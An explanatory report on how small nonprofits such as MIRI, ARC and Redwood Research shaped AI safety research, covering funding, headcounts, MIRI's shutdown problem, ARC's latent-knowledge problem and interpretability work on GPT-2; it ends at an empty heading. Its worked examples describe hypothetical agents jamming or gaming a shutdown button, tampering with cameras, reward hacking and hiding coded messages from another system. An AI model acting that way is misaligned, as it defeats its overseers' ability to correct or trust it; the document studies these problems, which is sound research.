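# How small independent research organizations shaped the agenda of AI safety research

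## What the small organizations are and how the field began

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Large AI companies, governments and universities now employ people to do it, but much of the field began in nonprofits with a handful of staff, on internet forums and in short paid programmes for newcomers. It is harder to establish how far the people in those places decided what everyone else now studies. Others may also have thought of some of the research problems they worked on, and any company that built a capable enough model might have run into the rest.

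Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition, under which a project belongs to the field exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm comes from a biased hiring tool or a machine that escapes human control. They also show that people in the field often talk as if catastrophic risks from future systems were the whole subject, and treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. The small organizations grew up around this narrower meaning, and this report mostly uses "AI safety" in the same way. That choice leaves out research on algorithmic fairness, much of it from universities, and makes the small organizations look more central than they would under the broad definition.

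Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge results and which of them get a hearing as experts. The term *research agenda* covers much of this. It refers to the problems a group treats as important, the methods it accepts and the norms by which it judges results. Two groups can study the same problem and still have different agendas. For example, one group might study deceptive AI by proving theorems about idealized reasoners and count only a proof as progress, while another might run tests designed to elicit deception from existing models and count a well-documented lie as progress.

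### Kinds of organization

In this report, a small independent organization is one that does research or training, has between one and roughly a hundred people, and is not part of a university, government or frontier company. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models.

Research nonprofits are the most familiar kind. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR and Apollo Research followed two decades later. Training programmes, of which MATS is the best known, pay newcomers to do research under a mentor for weeks or months. Most require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory that one person maintains. There are also volunteer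 collectives. EleutherAI started in 2020 as an online group of people who wanted to train open language models, and hired staff only later.

Forums and funders do little research themselves, but the other organizations depend on them. Many researchers post their results on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Much of the early money came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort. The best-known funder, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

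"Independent" describes who controls an organization, which may still have close ties to others. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts none from employees of frontier companies, but its supporters include the British government's AI Security Institute, and its founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, describes a social world in which grantmakers, nonprofit researchers and company staff share offices, friendships and sometimes homes. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

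A few well-known organizations don't fit the definition neatly. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but its founders set out to build advanced AI from the start, so it counts as a frontier company throughout. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked like an independent group and had substantial private funding, but it was part of Oxford University, so it counts as a university body. Goodfire is a startup that studies what neural networks compute internally. It qualifies because it trains no frontier models and had about 29 staff in 2025, although its investors, unlike a charity's donors, expect a return. Crediting OpenAI's early safety work to the nonprofit world and FHI's books to Oxford would produce a very different history from crediting the work to a frontier company and the books to an independent group.

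### From 2000 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that this was wrong, and the institute turned to the problem of making an AI system's goals agree with human values, which researchers later named *alignment*. MIRI describes itself as the first organization to work on this as a technical problem. For several years, though, it mainly explained the problem in public, as Open Philanthropy noted when it later made MIRI a grant. Its sustained mathematical research came after 2013.

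The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. Its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI was one worry among several. AI became a bigger focus after 2009, when a chapter on it outgrew the book Bostrom was writing and eventually became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 and had about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of its long-serving members. FHI and MIRI both had a part in the origin of LessWrong, which grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog FHI started in November 2006, and a long series of posts by Yudkowsky about reasoning and AI.

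Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, giving the field a dedicated university centre in computer science. The next group of nonprofits appeared after large language models gave researchers something to experiment on. Redwood Research and ARC were both founded in 2021. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and built a team inside ARC to test what new models could do. That team became a separate organization, METR, in 2023. Apollo Research, which also tests models, grew out of MATS and started the same year. Some of these founders had learned to do research at a frontier company, so ideas were already moving between the companies and the small organizations before the latter had any influence.

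By one tally, founders started 24 AI safety organizations in 2024, more than in any other year, compared with seven in 2025. Many had a few employees and specialized in one area. Goodfire, Transluce and Simplex worked on interpretability, and Palisade Research and Gray Swan worked on AI security. Recently founded organizations are easier to find than older ones, so the true increase over earlier years may have been smaller.

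The two oldest organizations both left technical research in 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a four-paragraph statement replaced its website that day.

MIRI survived but changed its work. Its leaders concluded in 2020 that their main research effort had largely failed, and in 2023 they made policy and public communication their priority. In 2024 MIRI parted with the team that studied the mathematics of idealized agents. This puzzled at least one reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), who pointed out that if halting AI development was meant to gain time, someone would still have to use that time for research. MIRI also started a programme that year on the technical side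 of AI governance. By December 2025 MIRI (2025) described two teams, one for communications and one for governance, both working towards an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the campaign raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, and that MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving.

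### How many people work in the field

The usual figures for the size of the field come from one person's estimates. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that about 400 people worked full-time in the field, 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, strategy and similar work. A 2025 update raised the total to about 1,100, including 600 in technical research. The author searched for organizations, partly with an AI tool, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then guessed how many people at each worked full-time on safety.

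Readers found some of the figures too high and others too low. The 2025 list included 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but someone who worked there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. Other readers found the figures for Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30) too low. The most serious objection came from an academic, who pointed out that the method counts only the staff of organizations with a safety label. It therefore misses university researchers who study the same questions under another name, as well as many Chinese institutes. He granted that some employees of safety organizations don't work on safety, but he expected the omissions to outweigh that overcount.

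Figures for the early years are even less reliable. The update assumes that every organization had its present size from the day it opened, which inflates the earlier headcounts. The estimate for technical researchers in 2016 rose from under 50 in the first version to over 100 in the second. The same assumption affects the estimated growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year.

Still, the 2025 list gives a rough idea of where people worked. Under the definition above, somewhat more than half of the technical staff belonged to small independent organizations, including startups. University groups had about 130 people, frontier companies about 90 and government bodies about 50. Around two-thirds of the small organizations had five people or fewer. Adding the academics missing from the list would shrink the independent share, perhaps by a lot.

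No comparable total for 2026 had appeared by the spring of that year. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, a few more than the year before, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Barnes said she could raise the money for a team several times as large but could not find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. Fellowships were on course to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the workforce of 2025. Most were at the start of their careers, and it is unclear how many will stay in the field.

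### Why it started outside universities

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded work on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. This poor reputation also made public money scarce. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear place in one discipline, and FHI began with none of these. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides the director, and they sometimes wrote about less relevant topics to pay the bills.

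People in the field also complain that academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, and he compares that delay in frontier AI to three years in other fields. The other common complaint is that universities lack computing power. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can match.

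These reasons apply to different periods. Low standing better explains why the field began outside universities in the 2000s. Slow journals and a shortage of chips cannot explain it, because MIRI and FHI worked with arguments and mathematics, and less than a decade ago a handful of chips was enough to train a language model. Speed may explain why founders in the 2020s still avoided universities after the subject had become respectable. The need for computing power is a stronger reason to work at a frontier company than at a nonprofit, because nonprofits, like universities, cannot afford 100,000 chips, and small organizations work on models that others have trained.

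Sandberg's history of FHI gives university administration as another reason for working outside universities. FHI's staff once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Hiring senior people from outside philosophy was nearly impossible. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape such rules and became an independent organization. Sandberg warns that his account is not unbiased, and he concedes that FHI neglected university politics and misjudged how colleagues would receive its messages. FHI was also only one institute in one philosophy faculty, so its experience does not show that universities cannot house this work. Russell's centre at Berkeley has run since 2016, and Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students.

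### Three tests of influence

A claim that some small organization shaped the field can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

Dated documents are mostly what establish who posed a problem first, and they give MIRI a strong claim to have done so for alignment. But an early date by itself is little evidence of influence, since a problem can sit on a website for ten years without affecting anyone.

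Other people took up a problem if they cited the work on it, hired its authors, repeated its experiments or wrote its tests into company policy. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) used this kind of evidence in its closing statement, noting that leading AI companies and government agencies now pursue topics that once survived at the margins of a philosophy department. Sandberg is more careful about the credit, writing that FHI was not the only early actor on many of those topics and that outside associates often did most of the work of building the field.

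The hardest test of an organization's influence is whether others would have taken up the problem anyway. It helps to know whether anyone without ties to the small organizations reached the same problem at about the same time, and whether a company had commercial reasons to solve it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit much of the field's early technical agenda to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or OpenAI. But MIRI and FHI had by then been arguing about the subject in public for more than a decade, and a reader cannot tell from the paper how much of its agenda would have existed without them. An organization may also have taken up a problem only a few years before others would have, which is a smaller but more common achievement than inventing the problem.

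## How MIRI and ARC turned worries into research problems

People worried about machines that would resist shutdown long before anyone researched the problem, but researchers could do little with the worry alone. MIRI and later ARC took much the same approach. They picked a case simple enough to describe completely, wrote down what a solution would have to achieve, published their own failed attempts and asked outsiders to do better.

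### How MIRI chose its problems

MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* is a packet of papers from 2014 and early 2015, with an overview, six papers on separate topics and a bibliography. MIRI hoped the open problems in it would guide newcomers. In the overview, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to build an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) that reliably pursues the goals it has. They also ask how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes.

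MIRI's research agenda lists four criteria for choosing problems. Researchers had to be able to make progress straight away, and few people could be working on the problem already. Solving it had to help make AI safe in particular, since plenty of people were making AI more capable. It also had to be a problem that nobody could safely leave for a later AI system to solve. MIRI left out program verification, which means proving that software does what its specification requires, because it already had a lively research community. It also left out problems that ordinary AI research would probably solve anyway. Choosing neglected problems gives MIRI a better claim to have caused the work on them, but it also meant that the agenda had little to do with what most AI researchers were doing.

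One topic on the list came up again at ARC seven years later. Suppose someone wants to score an AI system by how much diamond it produces, and defines diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. The system's model of the world may not contain atoms, perhaps because it represents everything in terms of quantum physics. To apply the score, someone has to find what corresponds to diamond in that model. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things assumed to exist in a description of the world.

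### The shutdown problem

MIRI presented "corrigibility" as a new problem area in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014). *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which appeared at a workshop the following January, describes a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system lets them change it or turn it off and does not deceive them. It also repairs its own safety measures, or at least reports that they are broken, and builds only systems that behave the same way. Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors, worked at Oxford's FHI, so the university shares the credit.

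No one could turn all of that into mathematics at once, so they studied a single button. They wanted a scoring rule, or *utility function*, for an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score. The rule had to meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. Any new system it builds also obeys the button.
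5. In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 5 points. If it would lose only 1 point by jamming the button, it expects 9 points from doing so, and it jams the button. Rewarding the agent for shutting down can cause the opposite problem. If shutdown earns 20 points, the agent does best when someone presses the button, and it may do something alarming to make that happen.

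A payment of exactly 10 points makes the agent indifferent, but only until its prospects change. If it wins a lottery and now expects 50 points from running, it has a reason to protect itself again. Soares and colleagues therefore use a variation on a technique of Armstrong's in which the compensation depends on the agent's earlier action, *a*:

compensation(*a*) = expected normal score after *a* if nobody presses − expected shutdown score after *a* if somebody presses

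When someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives compensation on top of its shutdown score, set so that a press and no press have the same expected value for any action it takes. MIRI's paper "Corrigibility" proves that such an agent won't give up even a tiny fraction of a point to make a press more or less likely. The agent also shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then nothing it does can change the compensation.

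The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and the effort of connecting the machines to the shutdown button would lower its score by 0.1 points. If someone presses the button, the shutdown score is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running.

| The agent's choice | Score if nobody presses | Shutdown score | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
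|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the machines | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Leave them unconnected | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves the machines unconnected, since that earns it 0.1 points more in both cases. A larger penalty would make no difference, because the compensation would grow by the same amount.

Soares and colleagues illustrate another failure with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula bases the compensation for shutdown on the cases where nobody presses the button, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of those cases. The agent now expects 10 points either way, so it builds the arm. An agent with more options might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it lost.

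MIRI's paper "Corrigibility" rejects two simple ways to make an agent accept correction. The first is to make the agent unsure about its goals, so that it has something to learn from people. But an agent that tries to find out what gives people the most internal satisfaction may start testing drugs on them, and will still resist anyone who tries to stop it. The second is to penalize deception, but this leaves the agent with a motive to deceive, and it will look for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

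The paper ends without a solution. Soares and colleagues suspect that the fourth and fifth conditions conflict, because an agent that behaves exactly as normal until someone presses the button won't spend any effort preserving the button. Later theorists have confirmed that indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction, but does not stop it from neglecting equipment that it needs only during shutdown. Philosophers have also taken up the problem. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends building systems whose goal is their own shutdown, and tries to answer the 2015 objection that such systems would manipulate people into pressing the button.

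### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's best-known problem starts from a trained neural network. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that runs the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's video and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would look good to people.

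Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might also produce a reassuring video by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. ARC argues that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly. The problem is to extract this *latent knowledge*, which the model has but doesn't show in its output.

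The obvious approach is to attach a second output, which ARC calls the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The trainers use simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope the reporter stays honest in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the "direct translator", puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The other, the "human simulator", reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If people label 1,000 clips without mistakes, both reporters match every label, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator, which is the honest one. If people mislabel 10 clips, the translator matches 990 labels, while the simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 1,000. The two reporters give different answers only once the tampering is good enough to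 fool people, and by then no one can supply the correct label.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* used the example of a chatbot to explain the same difficulty to a wider audience. Training the chatbot on questions with known answers might teach it to tell the truth, or to say whatever the questioner thinks is true. Asking the chatbot would not reveal which it had learned.

ARC looks for solutions through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that method would fail. In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the true labels. The breaker answers by describing a reporter that reasons like an extremely thorough human observer. It would detect every trick a human operator could invent, but not an attack that relies on physics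 unknown to humans.

The builder then brings in AI assistants to teach people more about the world. The breaker replies that the predictor might gain knowledge through training far more efficiently than any assistant could explain it. Finally, the builder has people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, and the breaker points out that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

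That is very close to MIRI's problem of 2014, as ARC acknowledged. ARC's first technical report described its main contribution as a more precise account of why the problem is hard, along with many possible approaches. MIRI therefore deserves more credit for the underlying question. By restating it for systems that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, ARC gave machine learning researchers much more to work with.

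### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had published, even if ARC could think of a new one. The top prize was $50,000. ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it rewarded some ideas it had already thought of and encouraged entrants to ask "dumb questions".

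ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000 awarded. No one won the top prize, and ARC published counterexamples to the main groups of prizewinning ideas.

In one winning entry, Sam Marks described a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the untouched room. The robber takes one second to put up the screen on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. An honest reporter would give almost the same answer about the last two attempts, because almost the same thing happened, but a human simulator would suddenly change its answer. Marks therefore proposed penalizing reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. ARC replied that the predictor's internal state may also change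 abruptly. For example, if it stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

The most popular approach was to train the reporter to be useful to a second AI system, on the theory that true answers carry more useful information. ARC first objected that the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing. Several entrants had ways of preventing that. ARC then suggested that the reporter could hide the code in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon.

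ARC received more good entries than it expected, but they were also more alike than it expected, and most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC may have covered most of the promising ideas, but the entrants were also likely to think alike because they had all read the same long report and the rules directed them towards methods that look inside the model. The contest was better at recruiting people than at finding new ideas. The winners included Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, and Marks went on to study how language models represent truth.

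### Latent knowledge after the contest

Most later research has addressed a weaker version of ARC's question, which researchers can test on existing language models. In late 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley trained a small detector on a model's internal activity. They gave it pairs of contradictory statements without telling it which were true. They required only that the probabilities it assigned to the two statements add up to about one and not both be close to one half. On average the detector was somewhat more accurate than the model's own answers.

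A year later, a Google DeepMind team that included Varma showed that features unrelated to truth can meet both requirements. For example, when the text mentioned a character's opinion, the detector could track that opinion instead of the truth. This was a mild version of ARC's human simulator in a real model.

Researchers at EleutherAI borrowed ARC's name for the problem. They trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the question, then recovered most of the correct answers from the models' internal activity. Research on lie detection uses similar methods. In all these experiments, the researchers know the correct answers and can check their results against them. ARC was asking about knowledge that no human could check, so success on these tests is encouraging but doesn't answer ARC's question.

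### A list from inside the companies

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made a different kind of list. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. The other two were at Stanford and Berkeley, and the one at Berkeley was Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC. They wanted problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the latest machine learning, and they illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

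- The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects).
- It earns its reward for a tidy office by covering messes up or switching off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to decide which lost objects to throw away, though it can't ask people about every one (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

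MIRI had deliberately avoided subjects with an existing literature. Amodei and colleagues included two such subjects, safe exploration and distributional shift, which machine learning researchers would surely have continued to study without any AI safety organization. They found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, which are closer to MIRI's concerns. *Corrigibility* opens with a similar failure, from a 2002 experiment by researchers outside both MIRI and the frontier companies. An evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, and its solution turned part of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

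Amodei and colleagues also looked for flaws in their own proposals. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalize the robot for any difference between the room's present and original states. But the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. It works better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, although stopping could itself cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box. This process is much like ARC's later game, except that Amodei and colleagues followed their arguments with suggestions for experiments.

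*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, covers side effects, reward gaming, safe exploration and distributional shift. It also covers safe interruption, which came from a 2016 paper by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. OpenAI's public collection of training environments already had a simple interruption task. Amodei and colleagues had mentioned shutdown only in passing, but within three years of *Corrigibility*, researchers at two frontier companies were testing a problem related to it. The problem had reached DeepMind partly through Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*.

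### Were the problems too far from real systems?

When Google published the list, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues likewise warned that extreme scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. *Corrigibility* is hard to criticize as imprecise, since it contains six theorems. A fairer objection is that the theorems concern agents with an explicit scoring rule and exact expectations, and nobody builds a language model that way.

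Soares and colleagues anticipated this. They wanted a small model for studying bad incentives. They did not expect anyone to install their button, and thought the eventual theory would probably look nothing like theirs. Soares and Fallenstein defended such work with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers needed the idea before they could understand why practical shortcuts worked.

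The analogy is weaker for learning systems. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that applications have often come before theory, and argued that theory should come first when mistakes could cost lives. But companies built powerful language models without waiting for theory, and a theory of ideal agents may not describe those models.

ARC had a better reply, because its imaginary vault at least contained a network trained in the usual way. Christiano and colleagues accepted that a real predictor would be much messier than theirs, which reasons by a single statistical procedure. They argued that it would be strange for a training method to produce honesty in messy systems and fail in the simple one. They also feared that methods tested only on today's AI would break down soon after AI overtook people, leaving too little time to invent new ones. They could test and discard ideas quickly on paper.

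With this approach, ARC could reject a method that would have worked well in practice, because one conceivable failure is enough to eliminate it, even if that failure is very unlikely. Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it was hard. The contest helped more with understanding the difficulty than with finding a solution.

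### Why MIRI left technical research

In 2020, MIRI's leaders judged that an engineering-heavy programme begun in 2017 had failed. Work on the theory of agents continued on a smaller scale for another four years. MIRI's decision to leave the field is therefore not simply a verdict on its 2014 agenda, as is sometimes assumed.

MIRI (2024) gave lack of time as the main reason for the change. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment soon enough, and they counted MIRI's own research among the work that had made too little progress. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had described smarter-than-human AI as probably decades away. When most MIRI researchers were polled in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that human-level general AI was nine years away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected.

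Meanwhile, politics looked more promising than before. An article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week, and senators were asking experts how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, described the new hope as an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further and thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting alignment.

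One staff member dissented in MIRI's announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greatest strength and that it should produce technical work to support safety standards. A reader predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

The agent theorists, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI had considered giving them a new focus, or keeping them as a separate group under its legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, someone who was helping them said they would be better off outside an organization that had no hope for their work. Supporters then set up a network, AFFINE, to raise money for several of them. AFFINE received only small grants, and the researchers mostly had to apply for funding individually.

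In December 2025, MIRI still supported what it called "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. About $2.3 million of its $8 million budget for 2026 was for research, and most of that research money was for governance. Money was not the main obstacle by then, since Moskovitz's gift, the fundraiser and another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor roughly tripled MIRI's reserves in 2026. MIRI planned to spend the reserves on new staff and more ambitious projects.

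## How interpretability became a safety subject

MIRI and ARC did mostly theoretical safety research, whereas interpretability researchers examine real neural networks to find out how they arrive at their outputs. This matters for safety because an AI system might behave well in tests for the wrong reasons, and examining its internal computations might reveal that. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a network's behaviour by those computations, and the term also refers to the community that does this work. Researchers at a frontier company named the field and wrote its first research programme. Small organizations joined a little later and contributed worked examples, software and lists of problems.

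### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying neural networks the way biologists study cells. All six authors worked at OpenAI. The article opened Circuits, a series that ran in the online journal Distill until 2021 and focused mainly on InceptionV1, a model that classifies images. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, small units that each combine the previous layer's outputs using adjustable connection strengths called *weights*. According to Distill, a group could realistically work through that many neurons one at a time.

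*Zoom In* makes three claims:

- **Features.** The basic units of a network are features, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Each one corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a particular combination of neurons. Sometimes a single neuron is enough.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can work out from the weights what a circuit computes.
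- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

The evidence was best for simple features. To check that certain neurons detect curves, Olah and colleagues showed them artificial curves at many angles, and rotated photographs until a detector for a neighbouring angle responded instead. They also built detectors by setting the weights by hand, following their account of how the originals worked, and these behaved much like the originals. For universality they had only anecdotal evidence, such as curve detectors in four well-known image models. They called all three claims speculative and noted that one of Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839 was badly wrong.

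Olah and colleagues had also found a serious obstacle to reading circuits. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this *superposition* and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. But if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are 25 possible relationships to sort out.

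OpenAI's researchers ran the project in the open. Anyone could join the discussion on Slack, and newcomers could ask there for a small project. The safety community noticed quickly. A forum post, also called *Zoom In*, recommended the article to alignment researchers, saying it made testable claims on which "you might actually be able to build a field".

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", credits Chris Olah with coining it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image model's decision. Saliency maps were then the dominant method in computer vision but were losing credibility. Several of the Circuits researchers later moved to Anthropic, where they turned to language models in 2021 and compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.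 One of their best-known findings was the *induction head*, a component that helps a model continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the induction head finds the earlier "A" and makes "B" more likely to come next.

### One sentence in GPT-2

The nonprofit Redwood Research produced what was then the most detailed account of a circuit in a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They liked the task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

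GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 *attention heads* in each. An attention head moves information from one word in the text to another. To find out which heads matter here, researchers use *activation patching*, which replaces part of the model's internal activity and measures the effect on its answer:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, where the right answer is "Mary", and save all its internal activity.
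2. Change the second "John" to "Mary" and run the model again. The right answer is now "John".
3. Run the changed sentence once more, but at one chosen place insert the activity saved from the original sentence. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Measure how far this moves the answer from "John" back towards "Mary".
5. Repeat the experiment for every layer, word position and head of interest.

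The measure is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that repeats part of Redwood's study, uses eight sentences of this type. Their average score was 3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Changing the second name turned the score into −3.55. The effect of a patch is therefore:

share restored = (score after patching + 3.55) / 7.10

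A patch that raises the score from −3.55 to 0 restores half the difference, and one that raises it to 3.55 restores all of it. In the early layers, only patches at the second name had much effect. In layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, the model moved the information to the final word, "to", where it makes its prediction. After that, only patches at the final word mattered.

Activation patching identifies the parts that matter but doesn't show how they connect. Wang and colleagues therefore developed *path patching*. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, let the change reach only one chosen destination, and held the other heads fixed. They worked backwards from the model's answer to the heads that influenced it, then to the heads that influenced those. They found 26 heads of seven kinds, although the conference abstract of *Interpretability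 in the Wild* gives 28.

| Kind of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the result to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
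| Name mover | 3 | Copy the other name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers stop working |

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the model's score fell by only 5%, because other heads unexpectedly took over. The researchers suspected that these backup heads resulted from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. They also guessed that the negative name movers might protect the model from being confidently wrong.

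*Interpretability in the Wild*, a paper from the nonprofit Redwood Research, described a circuit in GPT-2 small. Neel Nanda, in his walkthrough of the paper, called it perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. *Circuit Discovery*, a guide from the university research group Bau Lab, lists the paper's first author, Kevin Wang, as a Harvard freshman. So a small nonprofit and a student could do leading work in the field on a model that anyone could download.

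### How to tell whether an explanation is right

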